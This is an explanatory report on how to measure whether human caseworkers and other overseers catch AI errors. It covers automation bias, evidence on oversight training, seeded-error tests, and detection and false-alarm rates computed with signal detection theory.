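# Measuring whether human overseers catch AI errors

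## What it takes to catch an AI error

Human oversight of AI means that a person watches what an AI system produces and steps in when something is wrong. Organisations rely on it in medicine, hiring, lending and public administration, often as the last check before an output affects somebody. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns people to monitor the system and intervene, to reduce the risks of its use to an acceptable level. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe.

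The EU's AI Act requires oversight of this kind for high-risk systems, and public bodies cite it when defending their use of AI. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most British benefits, calls the human decision the "ultimate safeguard" on a fraud model it runs. Its value as a safeguard depends on how many of the system's mistakes the person catches.

### Overseers and the errors they look for

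An overseer is a person whom an organisation assigns to check an AI system's outputs and to act when they are wrong. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes overseers as usually either experts in the subject matter or people specially trained to detect AI failures. Where the system only advises a professional, the overseer is typically the system's own user, as AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out. For example, a radiologist who reads scans with an AI tool also oversees it. Gaube and colleagues also include people such as developers who watch for a gradual decline across many cases and compliance officers who enforce the rules. The work of overseers who see single outputs before they take effect is the hardest to assess.

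In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system reads each claim form together with the payslips, bank statements and letters in the file, and recommends that the office pay the claim, refuse it or change the amount. A caseworker opens the claim, sees the recommendation, and accepts, changes or rejects it. AI already does similar work in real agencies. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) cites an assessment across US states that found AI in use for benefits document processing, fraud detection and eligibility decisions. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (International Business Times UK, November 2026) reported that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a model to pick claims for review under Universal Credit, a British benefit, with staff making all decisions. DWP already uses another model at scale to score requests for advances, which are early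 payments to new claimants who are waiting for their first regular one. The model refers high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines them.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, distinguish two kinds of AI error, inaccurate outputs and unfair ones. For example, an output is inaccurate if the system reads a four-week payslip as covering two weeks, doubles the claimant's earnings and recommends refusing the claim. This is a natural error, meaning one the system made by itself in ordinary use rather than one somebody planted as a test.

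Unfairness is harder to identify. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering the year to March 2025, found that the model was 2.27 times as likely to refer a request from a non-UK national as one from a UK national. Employees who reviewed the referrals were about equally likely to refuse them in either group. So a larger share of legitimate non-UK claimants went through the extra check, though it did not find proportionally more fraud among the non-UK nationals referred. DWP undertook to retrain the model but saw minimal concern of discrimination, partly because the median delay for approved requests was one day. The IMA, a British watchdog for the rights of EU citizens, took up the matter with DWP and closed it without further action, as it reports in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

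Whether this pattern is unfair is debatable, since the model could be tracking a real difference in risk, which would also produce equal refusal rates. The pattern is equally hard for an overseer to detect either way. A careful person can find the misread payslip in a single file, but the referral ratio only shows up across many files, and each referral may look reasonable on its own.

### From a wrong output to a prevented harm

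An overseer can prevent harm from an AI error only if evidence of the mistake is available and the overseer notices that evidence, judges the output wrong, has the authority to act, and acts correctly. If any of these five conditions fails, the error gets through. The conditions closely follow the preconditions that Gaube and colleagues set out for successful monitoring and intervention.

To catch the misread payslip, the caseworker needs to see the payslip itself, with its dates. If the screen shows only total earnings and a recommendation to refuse, and the payslip sits in another system, even an able caseworker cannot catch the error. Gaube and colleagues note that the relevant cues may be hidden, late or scattered across systems. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in 1983, in a passage quoted in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European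 Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. She observed that organisations install automation because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. The operator cannot follow the computer's working in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Overseers can miss an error even when the evidence is on the screen, because they may not be looking at it. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. US investigators blamed the distraction, but they also found that Uber's design had done too little to make sure that the driver was overseeing the car. The second finding applies better to office work. People are poorly suited to long passive monitoring, and a caseworker on the fortieth straightforward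 claim of the afternoon may approve it without opening the payslip.

If the caseworker does open it, they see a four-week payslip next to an earnings figure twice as high as it should be. They then have to decide that the system is wrong, rather than their own reading of the rules. The recommendation itself makes this harder. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Explanations don't always help. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations lowered accuracy when they came with simple, easily read explanations. Newer systems may make this harder still, because their errors are often plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures, as *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) observes of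 AI in military use.

An overseer who notices an error may still be unable to correct it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support each one received. Client advisers had formal authority to override it. In practice, the EDPS reports, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An adviser in such an office could have noticed every error and corrected almost none, so a low override rate (the share of all outputs that overseers change or reject) would not show how many errors the advisers had noticed.

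From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices and, in the European Data Protection Supervisor's judgement, had the power and understanding to override them. Many passed them on without proper review, because internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

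A caseworker can also err in less obvious ways, such as rejecting the refusal but then entering the wrong pay period, or "correcting" a recommendation that was right. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a reversed arrangement for the US food-benefit programme, in which AI checks the caseworker's determination and a human reviewer then confirms or dismisses each flag. The simulation allows five minutes per flag and assumes that review leads to the correction of a real error 80 percent of the time. That is a sensible placeholder for modelling, but an agency that wanted to rely on the savings would have to measure its own rate.

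### How much oversight can achieve, and what it needs

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effectiveness, each more demanding than the one before.

- **Handover:** the human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If the system cannot read a scanned letter and passes the claim to the caseworker, the caseworker needs enough grasp of the situation to continue safely.
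- **Error detection:** the human identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. The misread payslip belongs here, because the system did not signal any doubt.
- **Synergy:** the human intervenes on wrong outputs and leaves good ones alone, up to the point where human and system together do better than either would alone.

Handover works only if the system recognises its own limits, and the EDPS lists the belief that it will as a flawed assumption about oversight. Synergy requires more than stopping AI errors, since a caseworker who rejected every recommendation would stop them all and still be useless. Sceptics doubt that anyone can reliably achieve synergy, but there is field evidence against that view. In *Better Together?* (2025), hundreds of US child-protection workers used an algorithm that scored, from 1 to 20, a child's risk of removal to foster care. The trial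 found that human oversight of the algorithm could improve both efficiency and equity.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold that four conditions on the overseer are necessary and jointly sufficient for catching an AI error.

*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what the risk is and which action would reduce it. It covers the first three steps of the chain. *Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference. An overseer lacks it if the stop button does not work or if managers forbid an override. *Self-control* means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion undermines it, as does a job dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander. *Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the people the system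 affects.

An overseer can fail the last condition without malice. The EDPS reports experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more inclined to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Sterz and colleagues suggest that accountability can also backfire, because overseers who must file a report after each override may let outputs stand that they would otherwise have changed if they expect to have no good explanation. A caseworker with a daily quota of claims has a similar incentive to leave a doubtful recommendation alone.

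Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list. They treat it as something that makes the conditions more likely to hold, so a competent caseworker with no authority is still ineffective. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. That seems right as philosophy, but it gives an office little to check, because a personnel file doesn't show self-control or fitting intentions. An office can, however, observe whether wrong recommendations get through.

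### Automation bias

Much of what goes wrong in noticing and judging is called automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias leads to two kinds of error.

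An *error of omission* occurs when the overseer misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a bank statement shows wages from a second job, the system raises no concern, and the caseworker approves the claim without opening the statement. An *error of commission* occurs when the overseer follows a wrong output. For example, the system recommends refusal based on the doubled earnings, and the caseworker refuses the claim although the payslip in the file contradicts them. The two errors are harder to tell apart when a system issues a recommendation on every claim, since "pay" is both advice and the absence of a warning. The distinction still matters for measurement, because a test made up entirely of wrongful refusals would not show whether caseworkers catch problems the system fails to flag, such as the second job.

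*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, found that correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8 percent and incorrect decision support raised them by 86.6 percent. When the alerts failed to appear, participants missed 28.7 percent more errors than they did with no alert system. They also acted on false alerts. The pattern persists with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as AI output when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

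*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI in pathology, uses a stricter measure, counting the cases in which a person's first judgement was right and a wrong output led them to change it. This isolates the system's influence, but it requires a record of what the person thought before seeing the output, which most workplaces do not keep. It also captures only errors of commission.

Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias is most likely with a reliable system, because attending to other tasks is then a rational use of time. After a long run without bad consequences, this can become what psychologists call learned carelessness. A review cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* found that people whose automation was constantly accurate made significantly more automation-bias errors than people whose automation varied in accuracy. A better system may therefore make fewer errors but leave a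 caseworker less ready to catch the next one.

One countermeasure is to hide the system's output from the overseer, at least until the overseer has formed a view. DWP does something like this with advances. Its employees see no risk score, are not told that a referral came from the model, and receive control-group referrals mixed in with the high-risk ones. But employees who do not know which referrals come from the model can hardly notice a pattern in its mistakes.

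### What an organisation can hold evidence of

A benefits office that wants to show that its caseworkers can catch AI errors may have any of four things on file.

| Evidence of | What the office could show | What could still be the case |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance at training | The caseworker completed a course on the AI system | The caseworker learned little from it |
| Knowledge | The caseworker can explain how the system works and which mistakes are typical | The caseworker cannot find such a mistake in a real file |
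| Ability shown in a test | The caseworker found the wrong recommendations in a set of claims with known answers | The caseworker looks less closely on an ordinary afternoon |
| Performance at work | How many wrong recommendations the caseworker caught and missed among live claims | The office misjudged which recommendations were wrong |

In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues similarly write that training is necessary to enable oversight but is not itself oversight. They propose separate measures for documentation, the overseer's knowledge, effectiveness in detection, and the system's performance with and without oversight. In its public record of the advances tool, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP puts "N/A" under required training. Neither that entry nor a long list of completed courses would prove how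 well the employees do their work. The "N/A" may only mean that they need no special course for a model whose referrals they cannot identify.

An overseer's performance at work is the closest measure of what the safeguard is meant to provide, but it is the hardest to establish because someone other than the overseer has to know the right answer. DWP's published figures, for example, show that the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud as a random control sample, but DWP counts a referral as correct when the employee refuses payment. This may be a workable way to track the model, but it cannot reveal the employee's own mistakes, because wrongly turning away a legitimate claimant also counts as a correct referral.

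## Why training does not prove competence

A benefits office can print a list of completed courses in a minute. To get from that list to the claim that its caseworkers catch the AI system's mistakes, it has to assume three things:

1. Training gives caseworkers knowledge of how the system works and how it goes wrong.
2. Caseworkers who have this knowledge can detect wrong outputs in a test.
3. Caseworkers who detect wrong outputs in a test also detect them at work.

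Researchers have tested the first two assumptions in experiments, with mixed results. Courses teach people something, but what they learn often does little to help them spot wrong answers.

### What people learn from a course

People say they know more about AI after training. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an exercise in which participants played the part of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, going through training. Afterwards, the 141 participants rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 among 133 people in a control group.

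Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, found more mixed results among 36 Estonian secondary-school students. They randomly assigned the students to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. Students who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it. But they rated their gain on its limitations and risks, which matter most to an overseer, at 2.95 on a four-point scale, against 2.77 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

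Self-ratings are weak evidence of competence. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave 116 French pupils a questionnaire about their familiarity with generative AI and their attitudes to it, then had them solve science problems with a chatbot. The correlation between questionnaire and problem scores was 0.01. *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, a research summary from Neuroscience News, reports that AI-literate users overestimated their own performance more than novices did. If an office ends its course by asking caseworkers how confident they feel, it could therefore get encouraging answers from people who are no better at the job than before.

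### Whether knowledge helps people catch errors

After reading, the Estonian students worked through eight maths puzzles. Each came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and they had to decide whether to use it. Four of the solutions were wrong. The errors were ChatGPT's own, since Puppart and Aru had picked puzzles that it got wrong in a convincing way.

Students who had read the longer text accepted 48.7 percent of the wrong solutions, compared with 55.9 percent in the control group. Their detection rate (the share of wrong outputs that people flag) was therefore about 7 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8 percent of the correct solutions, compared with 19.1 percent in the control group. Their false-alarm rate (the share of correct outputs that people flag) was therefore about 18 points higher, a statistically significant difference.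 The students seem to have grown more suspicious of ChatGPT without getting much better at telling when it was wrong.

Even when students were right to reject a solution, they usually didn't find the correct answer. Across both groups, they rejected 69 wrong solutions and then chose the right answer only 22 times, which is not much better than guessing among the four options they had.

This experiment was small and the course was very light, with students spending only 3.4 minutes longer on the full text than on the short one. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier experiments in which a short text did reduce reliance on wrong advice, in one case without making people reject more good advice.

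The 44 physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had far more preparation. They had all completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside conventional resources. Half, chosen at random, got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors.

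Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which advice each participant had seen. The scoring scheme in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave participants points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, their final choice and sensible next steps.

| | Sound advice (22 physicians) | Errors in three of six cases (22 physicians) | Adjusted difference, with 95% confidence interval |
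|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages probably understate the effect of a planted error, because half of the second group's cases contained sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those cases, the errors lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points in the cases that contained them.

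The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course and there was no untrained group for comparison. Untrained physicians might have lost 30 points to the same errors, or 14, as the trained physicians did. The trial does show that physicians can complete 20 hours of training, including instruction in critical evaluation, and still do much worse when the advice is wrong. A certificate therefore doesn't prove that a physician can catch AI errors, even if the course was good.

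The trial's other limits matter more for measuring oversight. The published result is a diagnostic score, not a detection rate, so a physician who noticed the error but had no better answer could score as badly as one who never noticed it. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it does not show whether the flawed advice made physicians perform worse than they would have alone. Its sample of 44 people diagnosing fictitious patients is also a narrow basis for a general estimate.

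A larger study in medical education also lacked a comparison group without training, so it cannot show what its lecture on AI contributed. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy rose overall, improving for 65 students and falling for 26. Both of these groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. The students could apparently tell that the chatbot had influenced their answers, but not whether it had made them more accurate.

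Perhaps general courses are too vague, and people need to learn about the particular way a system fails. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested this with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users even when they are wrong. Sixty adults with little chatbot experience ranked items in survival scenarios, discussed their ranking with an AI assistant and then submitted a final one. All watched a short video about AI and sycophancy, then 28 received general tips on writing prompts and 32 learned specific countermeasures, such as keeping their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism.

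People who received the specific training got advice that was less likely to repeat their wrong items at the same rank. But their final rankings were no more accurate than those of the group given general tips. A good first ranking, made before the assistant was involved, was a better predictor of a good final ranking. This suggests that knowing the benefit rules may help staff in a benefits office catch errors more than knowing about AI would, though a survival game with 60 people is only weak evidence for that.

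### Phishing training at a large hospital system

Computer security departments have faced the same problem for longer, and they test it directly. They send their own staff fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords, and count how many click. A fake email works like a seeded error, a known mistake that testers place among AI outputs to see whether the overseer catches it. The tasks are similar because employees also have to notice an occasional bad item among many ordinary ones while busy with something else.

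*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of phishing tests on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. Employees must take an online security course every year, and its videos and quizzes deal heavily with phishing. In an average month, about 84 percent were up to date with the course.

How recently employees had finished the course had no significant relationship with whether they clicked. Those who had finished it in the past month did about as well as those who had finished it more than a year earlier. Because the annual course had no randomly chosen control group, this comparison can't rule out that the course gave everyone a benefit that never faded. Ho and colleagues consider fading likely, since earlier studies found that what people learn in security training wears off within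 months.

The hospital system did run a randomised experiment on a different kind of training, given at the moment an employee clicked on a fake email. In four of five groups, the click led to a page of advice. Some pages were static text and others were interactive exercises, and some used the email that had fooled the employee. In the control group, the click led to an ordinary error page.

The trained groups clicked less, but only by 1.7 percentage points on average. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8 percent of recipients clicked on a fake notice about their Outlook password, while 30.8 percent clicked on one about vacation policy. A hospital that sent the vacation email in spring and the password email in autumn, with no control group, could have wrongly credited the large drop in clicks to its summer training. A benefits office would run the same risk if it tested its caseworkers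 on errors of different difficulty before and after training.

One reason for the small effect is that people hardly looked at the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. Employees who completed an interactive exercise were about 19 percent less likely to fail a later test than colleagues who received one but didn't finish it. This may be partly because people who finish exercises differ from those who don't. Ho and colleagues think that this doesn't explain the whole gap, because employees who finished a static page showed no such advantage. Each additional static page an employee completed was associated with an increase of about 18 percent in the likelihood of failure. This doesn't necessarily mean that static pages do harm, since only people who keep failing tests can complete several of them.

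The hospital system could have reported from its course records alone that five in six employees were up to date on their training. The fake emails showed that 56 percent of employees clicked at least once in eight months. This measure is still incomplete because it counts only responses to fake emails. Some of the improvement could have come from employees who also ignored genuine emails, as the Estonian students rejected correct solutions.

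### Practice on real failures

Researchers on automation have often been pessimistic about training. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, an influential 2010 review, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reported in 2017 that interventions against it, including training and exposure to failures, had had little success. The evidence still supports these conclusions if they mean that no training eliminates the bias. But some experiments found large reductions, and in the clearest of them participants experienced a failure themselves rather than just hearing about failures.

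Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, put engineering students in charge of a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and proposed a diagnosis. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also failed during training, missing two of ten faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback on what they had detected.

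In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly nine times and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80 percent overlooked it, compared with 18.2 percent of those who had practised on real misses. When the aid missed another fault a little later, the figures were 22.2 percent and still 18.2 percent. The students with only a warning had almost caught up, probably because they had now experienced a failure themselves. One such experience seems to produce most of the improvement, and in a benefits office it is better for staff to get it from a practice file than from a real case in which a claimant wrongly loses a month's money.

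The benefit was narrow. When the aid raised an alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74 percent of students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Practice on omissions had not protected students against errors of commission. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students instead met wrong diagnoses in training. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they watched the system no more closely when the aid was silent. Similarly, a caseworker who has practised on wrongful refusals may still overlook the undeclared second job that the AI system does not flag.

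People do get better at resisting wrong advice when the practice matches the later error. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested 88 students in a similar simulation. Half saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all saw one at the end. Two of the students who had seen the early failure (4.5 percent) followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the others (20.4 percent). These numbers are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction matches the spacecraft experiment with missed alarms.

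Five of those eleven students had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Most of them could not properly report afterwards what they had looked at. Requiring caseworkers to open the payslip before they decide would not help someone who looks at it the way these students looked at the readings.

These are old experiments with students and simple automation. The closest recent parallel with generative AI is the French school study. Clerc and colleagues gave some classes a two-hour workshop that explained how language models fail. Using actual chatbot answers, pupils practised predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the reply, and revising or asking again. The practice tasks came from different subjects than the later test. Two days after the workshop, all pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and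 half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

Pupils who took the workshop accepted 51.5 percent of the deficient prompts, compared with 66.7 percent for pupils who did not. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.9 percent for the others. They also judged the correctness of the chatbot's answers better. Their final scores were only slightly higher, at 11.4 against 10.3 out of 20. They were also better at telling good prompts from deficient ones, after accounting for any general readiness to reject, but the difference was not statistically significant. The workshop may mainly have made pupils act on doubts they already had, as Clerc and colleagues suggest, and that would be a real gain for oversight.

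The design leaves some doubt about the cause. The school's timetable determined which classes took the workshop, and 27 pupils who took it missed the test, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Instruction without practice can sometimes help too. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, cites a flight simulation in which people who were taught about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that a warning right before the task can also reduce errors, although warned participants still made more mistakes with a biased AI than people who worked without it. Both interventions are more specific than a typical awareness course because they tell people to distrust a particular tool on the task in front of them.

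### How long the benefit lasts

None of the successful experiments followed people for long. Bahner and colleagues tested their students on the day of the training, Reichenbach and colleagues within about two hours of the first failure, and Clerc and colleagues after two days. In the two-hour experiment, the effect may have begun to fade. None of the 22 students who saw five correct diagnoses after the early failure followed the wrong one at the end, but two of the 22 who saw twenty correct ones did. That difference could be chance, but it is also consistent with learned carelessness. A caseworker with a good AI system may see hundreds of correct recommendations between errors.

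Knowledge gained from security training can fade within months. In the earlier studies that Ho and colleagues review, employees and students scored better on quizzes right after a course but had lost the gain four to five months later. One study found that the gain had disappeared after a month. Skill from practice may last longer than facts from a video, but nobody has shown that it does for people who check AI outputs.

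An office that wants the benefit would therefore have to repeat the practice, with both wrong recommendations and missed problems, and work out for itself how often to do so. If it uses files with known answers, it can also count what each caseworker caught, missed and wrongly rejected in each round, so it no longer has to infer ability from attendance.

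## Detection rate, false alarms and how to calculate them

Once a benefits office knows the right answers for a set of claims, it can sort a caseworker's decisions on them into four groups. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. The caseworker flags 12 of the wrong ones and 18 of the 980 correct ones, and approves the rest.

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
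| Recommendation wrong | 12 (hits) | 8 (misses) | 20 |
| Recommendation correct | 18 (false alarms) | 962 (correct approvals) | 980 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that were rejected, here 12 out of 20, or 60 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct recommendations that were rejected, here 18 out of 980, or 1.8 percent. Neither rate can be calculated from the other, so a test has to contain both wrong and correct recommendations. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, illustrates this with a memory test. Someone who studies 25 faces and then says "yes" to having seen each of them scores 100 percent, but might say "yes" to any face. Similarly, a caseworker who rejects everything would get full marks on a test with only wrong recommendations.

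The share of flags that are right depends heavily on error prevalence, the share of outputs that are wrong. Here 12 of the 30 flags are right, or 40 percent. If 10 percent of recommendations were wrong and the caseworker caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates as before, 78 percent of the flags would be right. Managers may be tempted to look at the flags alone, because those are the claims that come back to them.

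Somebody also has to decide which recommendations count as wrong. That is easy for a misread payslip, but Langer and colleagues point out that an organisation must choose a standard of fairness before it can judge whether an output is unfair. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) taught participants a rule for who deserved a pay raise, based on three performance scores, and asked them to flag suspicious decisions. A decision that broke the rule counted as a possible case of discrimination. Without such a rule, an office cannot fill in the table for unfairness.

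### Why accuracy and override rate mislead

The caseworker judged 974 of the 1,000 recommendations correctly, for an overall accuracy of 97.4 percent. A colleague who approves everything without opening a file catches no errors but is right 980 times, for an accuracy of 98 percent. The colleague scores higher because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a very low false-alarm rate produces more mistakes than the caseworker's catches remove.

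The accuracy figure does give cause for concern. If every flag reverses the recommendation, the office ends up with 26 wrong decisions (the 8 errors the caseworker missed and 18 new ones), compared with 20 without the caseworker. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, notes that overseers sometimes introduce errors into outputs that were accurate or fair. EDPS counts oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and this caseworker's oversight might not meet that standard.

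Whether they do depends on what happens after a flag and how much harm each mistake causes. If a flag only sends the claim to a second person, the 18 false alarms take some staff time. If a flag stops the payment, 18 people with legitimate claims don't get their money. Accuracy is the same in both offices because it counts every mistake equally.

The override rate is even less informative. The caseworker's rate is 3 percent, but someone who flagged 30 recommendations at random would have the same rate and would catch, on average, fewer than one of the 20 errors.

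| | Caseworker | Approves everything | Flags 30 at random (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.4% | 98.0% | 95.1% |
| Override rate | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 0% | 3% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.8% | 0% | 3% |

An override rate can set an upper limit on the detection rate. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and an overseer rejects only 10, the detection rate can't be above 50 percent, and if the overseer rejects none, it is zero. But an override rate that seems reasonable doesn't show that the overseer rejected the recommendations that were wrong.

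The changes people make can also differ from the errors they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, experts reviewed a mix of correct outputs and planted errors. They disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct outputs. But they revised their own ratings at similar rates when the AI was right (17 percent) and when it was wrong (21 percent). The revisions alone would suggest that the experts could barely tell correct outputs from errors.

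A detection rate can mislead when it is reported without the false alarm rate. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five language models act as overseers and accept or reject restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. Overall, the models rejected more than 99 percent of the wrong recommendations. But one model also rejected 58 percent of the correct ones, and this rose to 96 percent as the recommendations came with longer accounts of how carefully another AI had supposedly checked them. Both rates are calculated the same way for human overseers.

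### Separating ability from readiness to flag

An overseer can raise the detection rate by getting better at spotting errors or simply by flagging more often. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. It dates from work on radar in the Second World War, according to a report on aviation security by CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California. Researchers have since applied it to medicine, forensic science and other fields. Langer and colleagues proposed using it for human oversight of AI, and Gaube and colleagues also take this approach.

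The theory assumes that every recommendation gives the caseworker some impression that something is wrong. Wrong recommendations give a stronger impression on average, but a correct one with untidy paperwork may look worse than a wrong one with a neat file. In the simplest version, the strength of the impression follows a bell curve for correct recommendations and a second bell curve, with the same width but a higher average, for wrong ones. The caseworker flags any recommendation whose impression is stronger than some threshold.

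Two numbers then describe the caseworker:

- **Sensitivity (d′)** is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. At zero, the caseworker cannot tell wrong recommendations from right ones.
- **Criterion (c)** is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive value means that the caseworker needs more evidence before flagging, and a negative value means that they need less.

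If the midpoint is zero, the curve for wrong recommendations has its centre at d′/2 and the curve for correct ones at −d′/2. The detection rate H is the part of the first curve above c, and the false-alarm rate FA is the part of the other curve above c. Solving for the two unknowns gives

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Spreadsheets include it, as NORM.S.INV in Excel. For the caseworker, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.0184) is −2.09, so d′ is about 2.34 and c is about 0.92. The caseworker is fairly good at telling wrong recommendations from right ones but needs strong evidence before flagging. For the colleague who flags at random, both rates are 3 percent, so d′ is zero.

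With the same ability but a threshold at the midpoint, the caseworker would catch 88 percent of the errors and wrongly flag 12 percent of the correct recommendations. That is 17 or 18 errors caught instead of 12, and about 118 false alarms instead of 18. An office could produce this change in a day by telling its staff to be more suspicious, without making anyone better at telling errors from correct recommendations.

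The Estonian students who read the longer text about ChatGPT seemed to become more suspicious, and the same calculation can measure by how much. From the group averages, their criterion was 0.15, compared with 0.51 for the control group, and their d′ was about 0.37, compared with 0.73. The experiment was too small to show that the text made students worse at telling correct from incorrect.

The criterion can shift without a visible change in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with different kinds of AI help or none. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present than people who worked without AI. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge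 had no effect on the criterion. If the same holds for benefits work, an agency could not change how readily its caseworkers flag errors by hiring more experienced ones.

Jakob and colleagues found that the harm a decision causes had a large effect on the criterion and only a small one on sensitivity. People more readily suspected discrimination when an employee was denied a raise than when one received it. A benefits office should therefore test its caseworkers on both wrongful refusals and wrongful payments, and calculate the results for each separately. Otherwise, a change in the mix of cases could be mistaken for a change in how caseworkers judge them.

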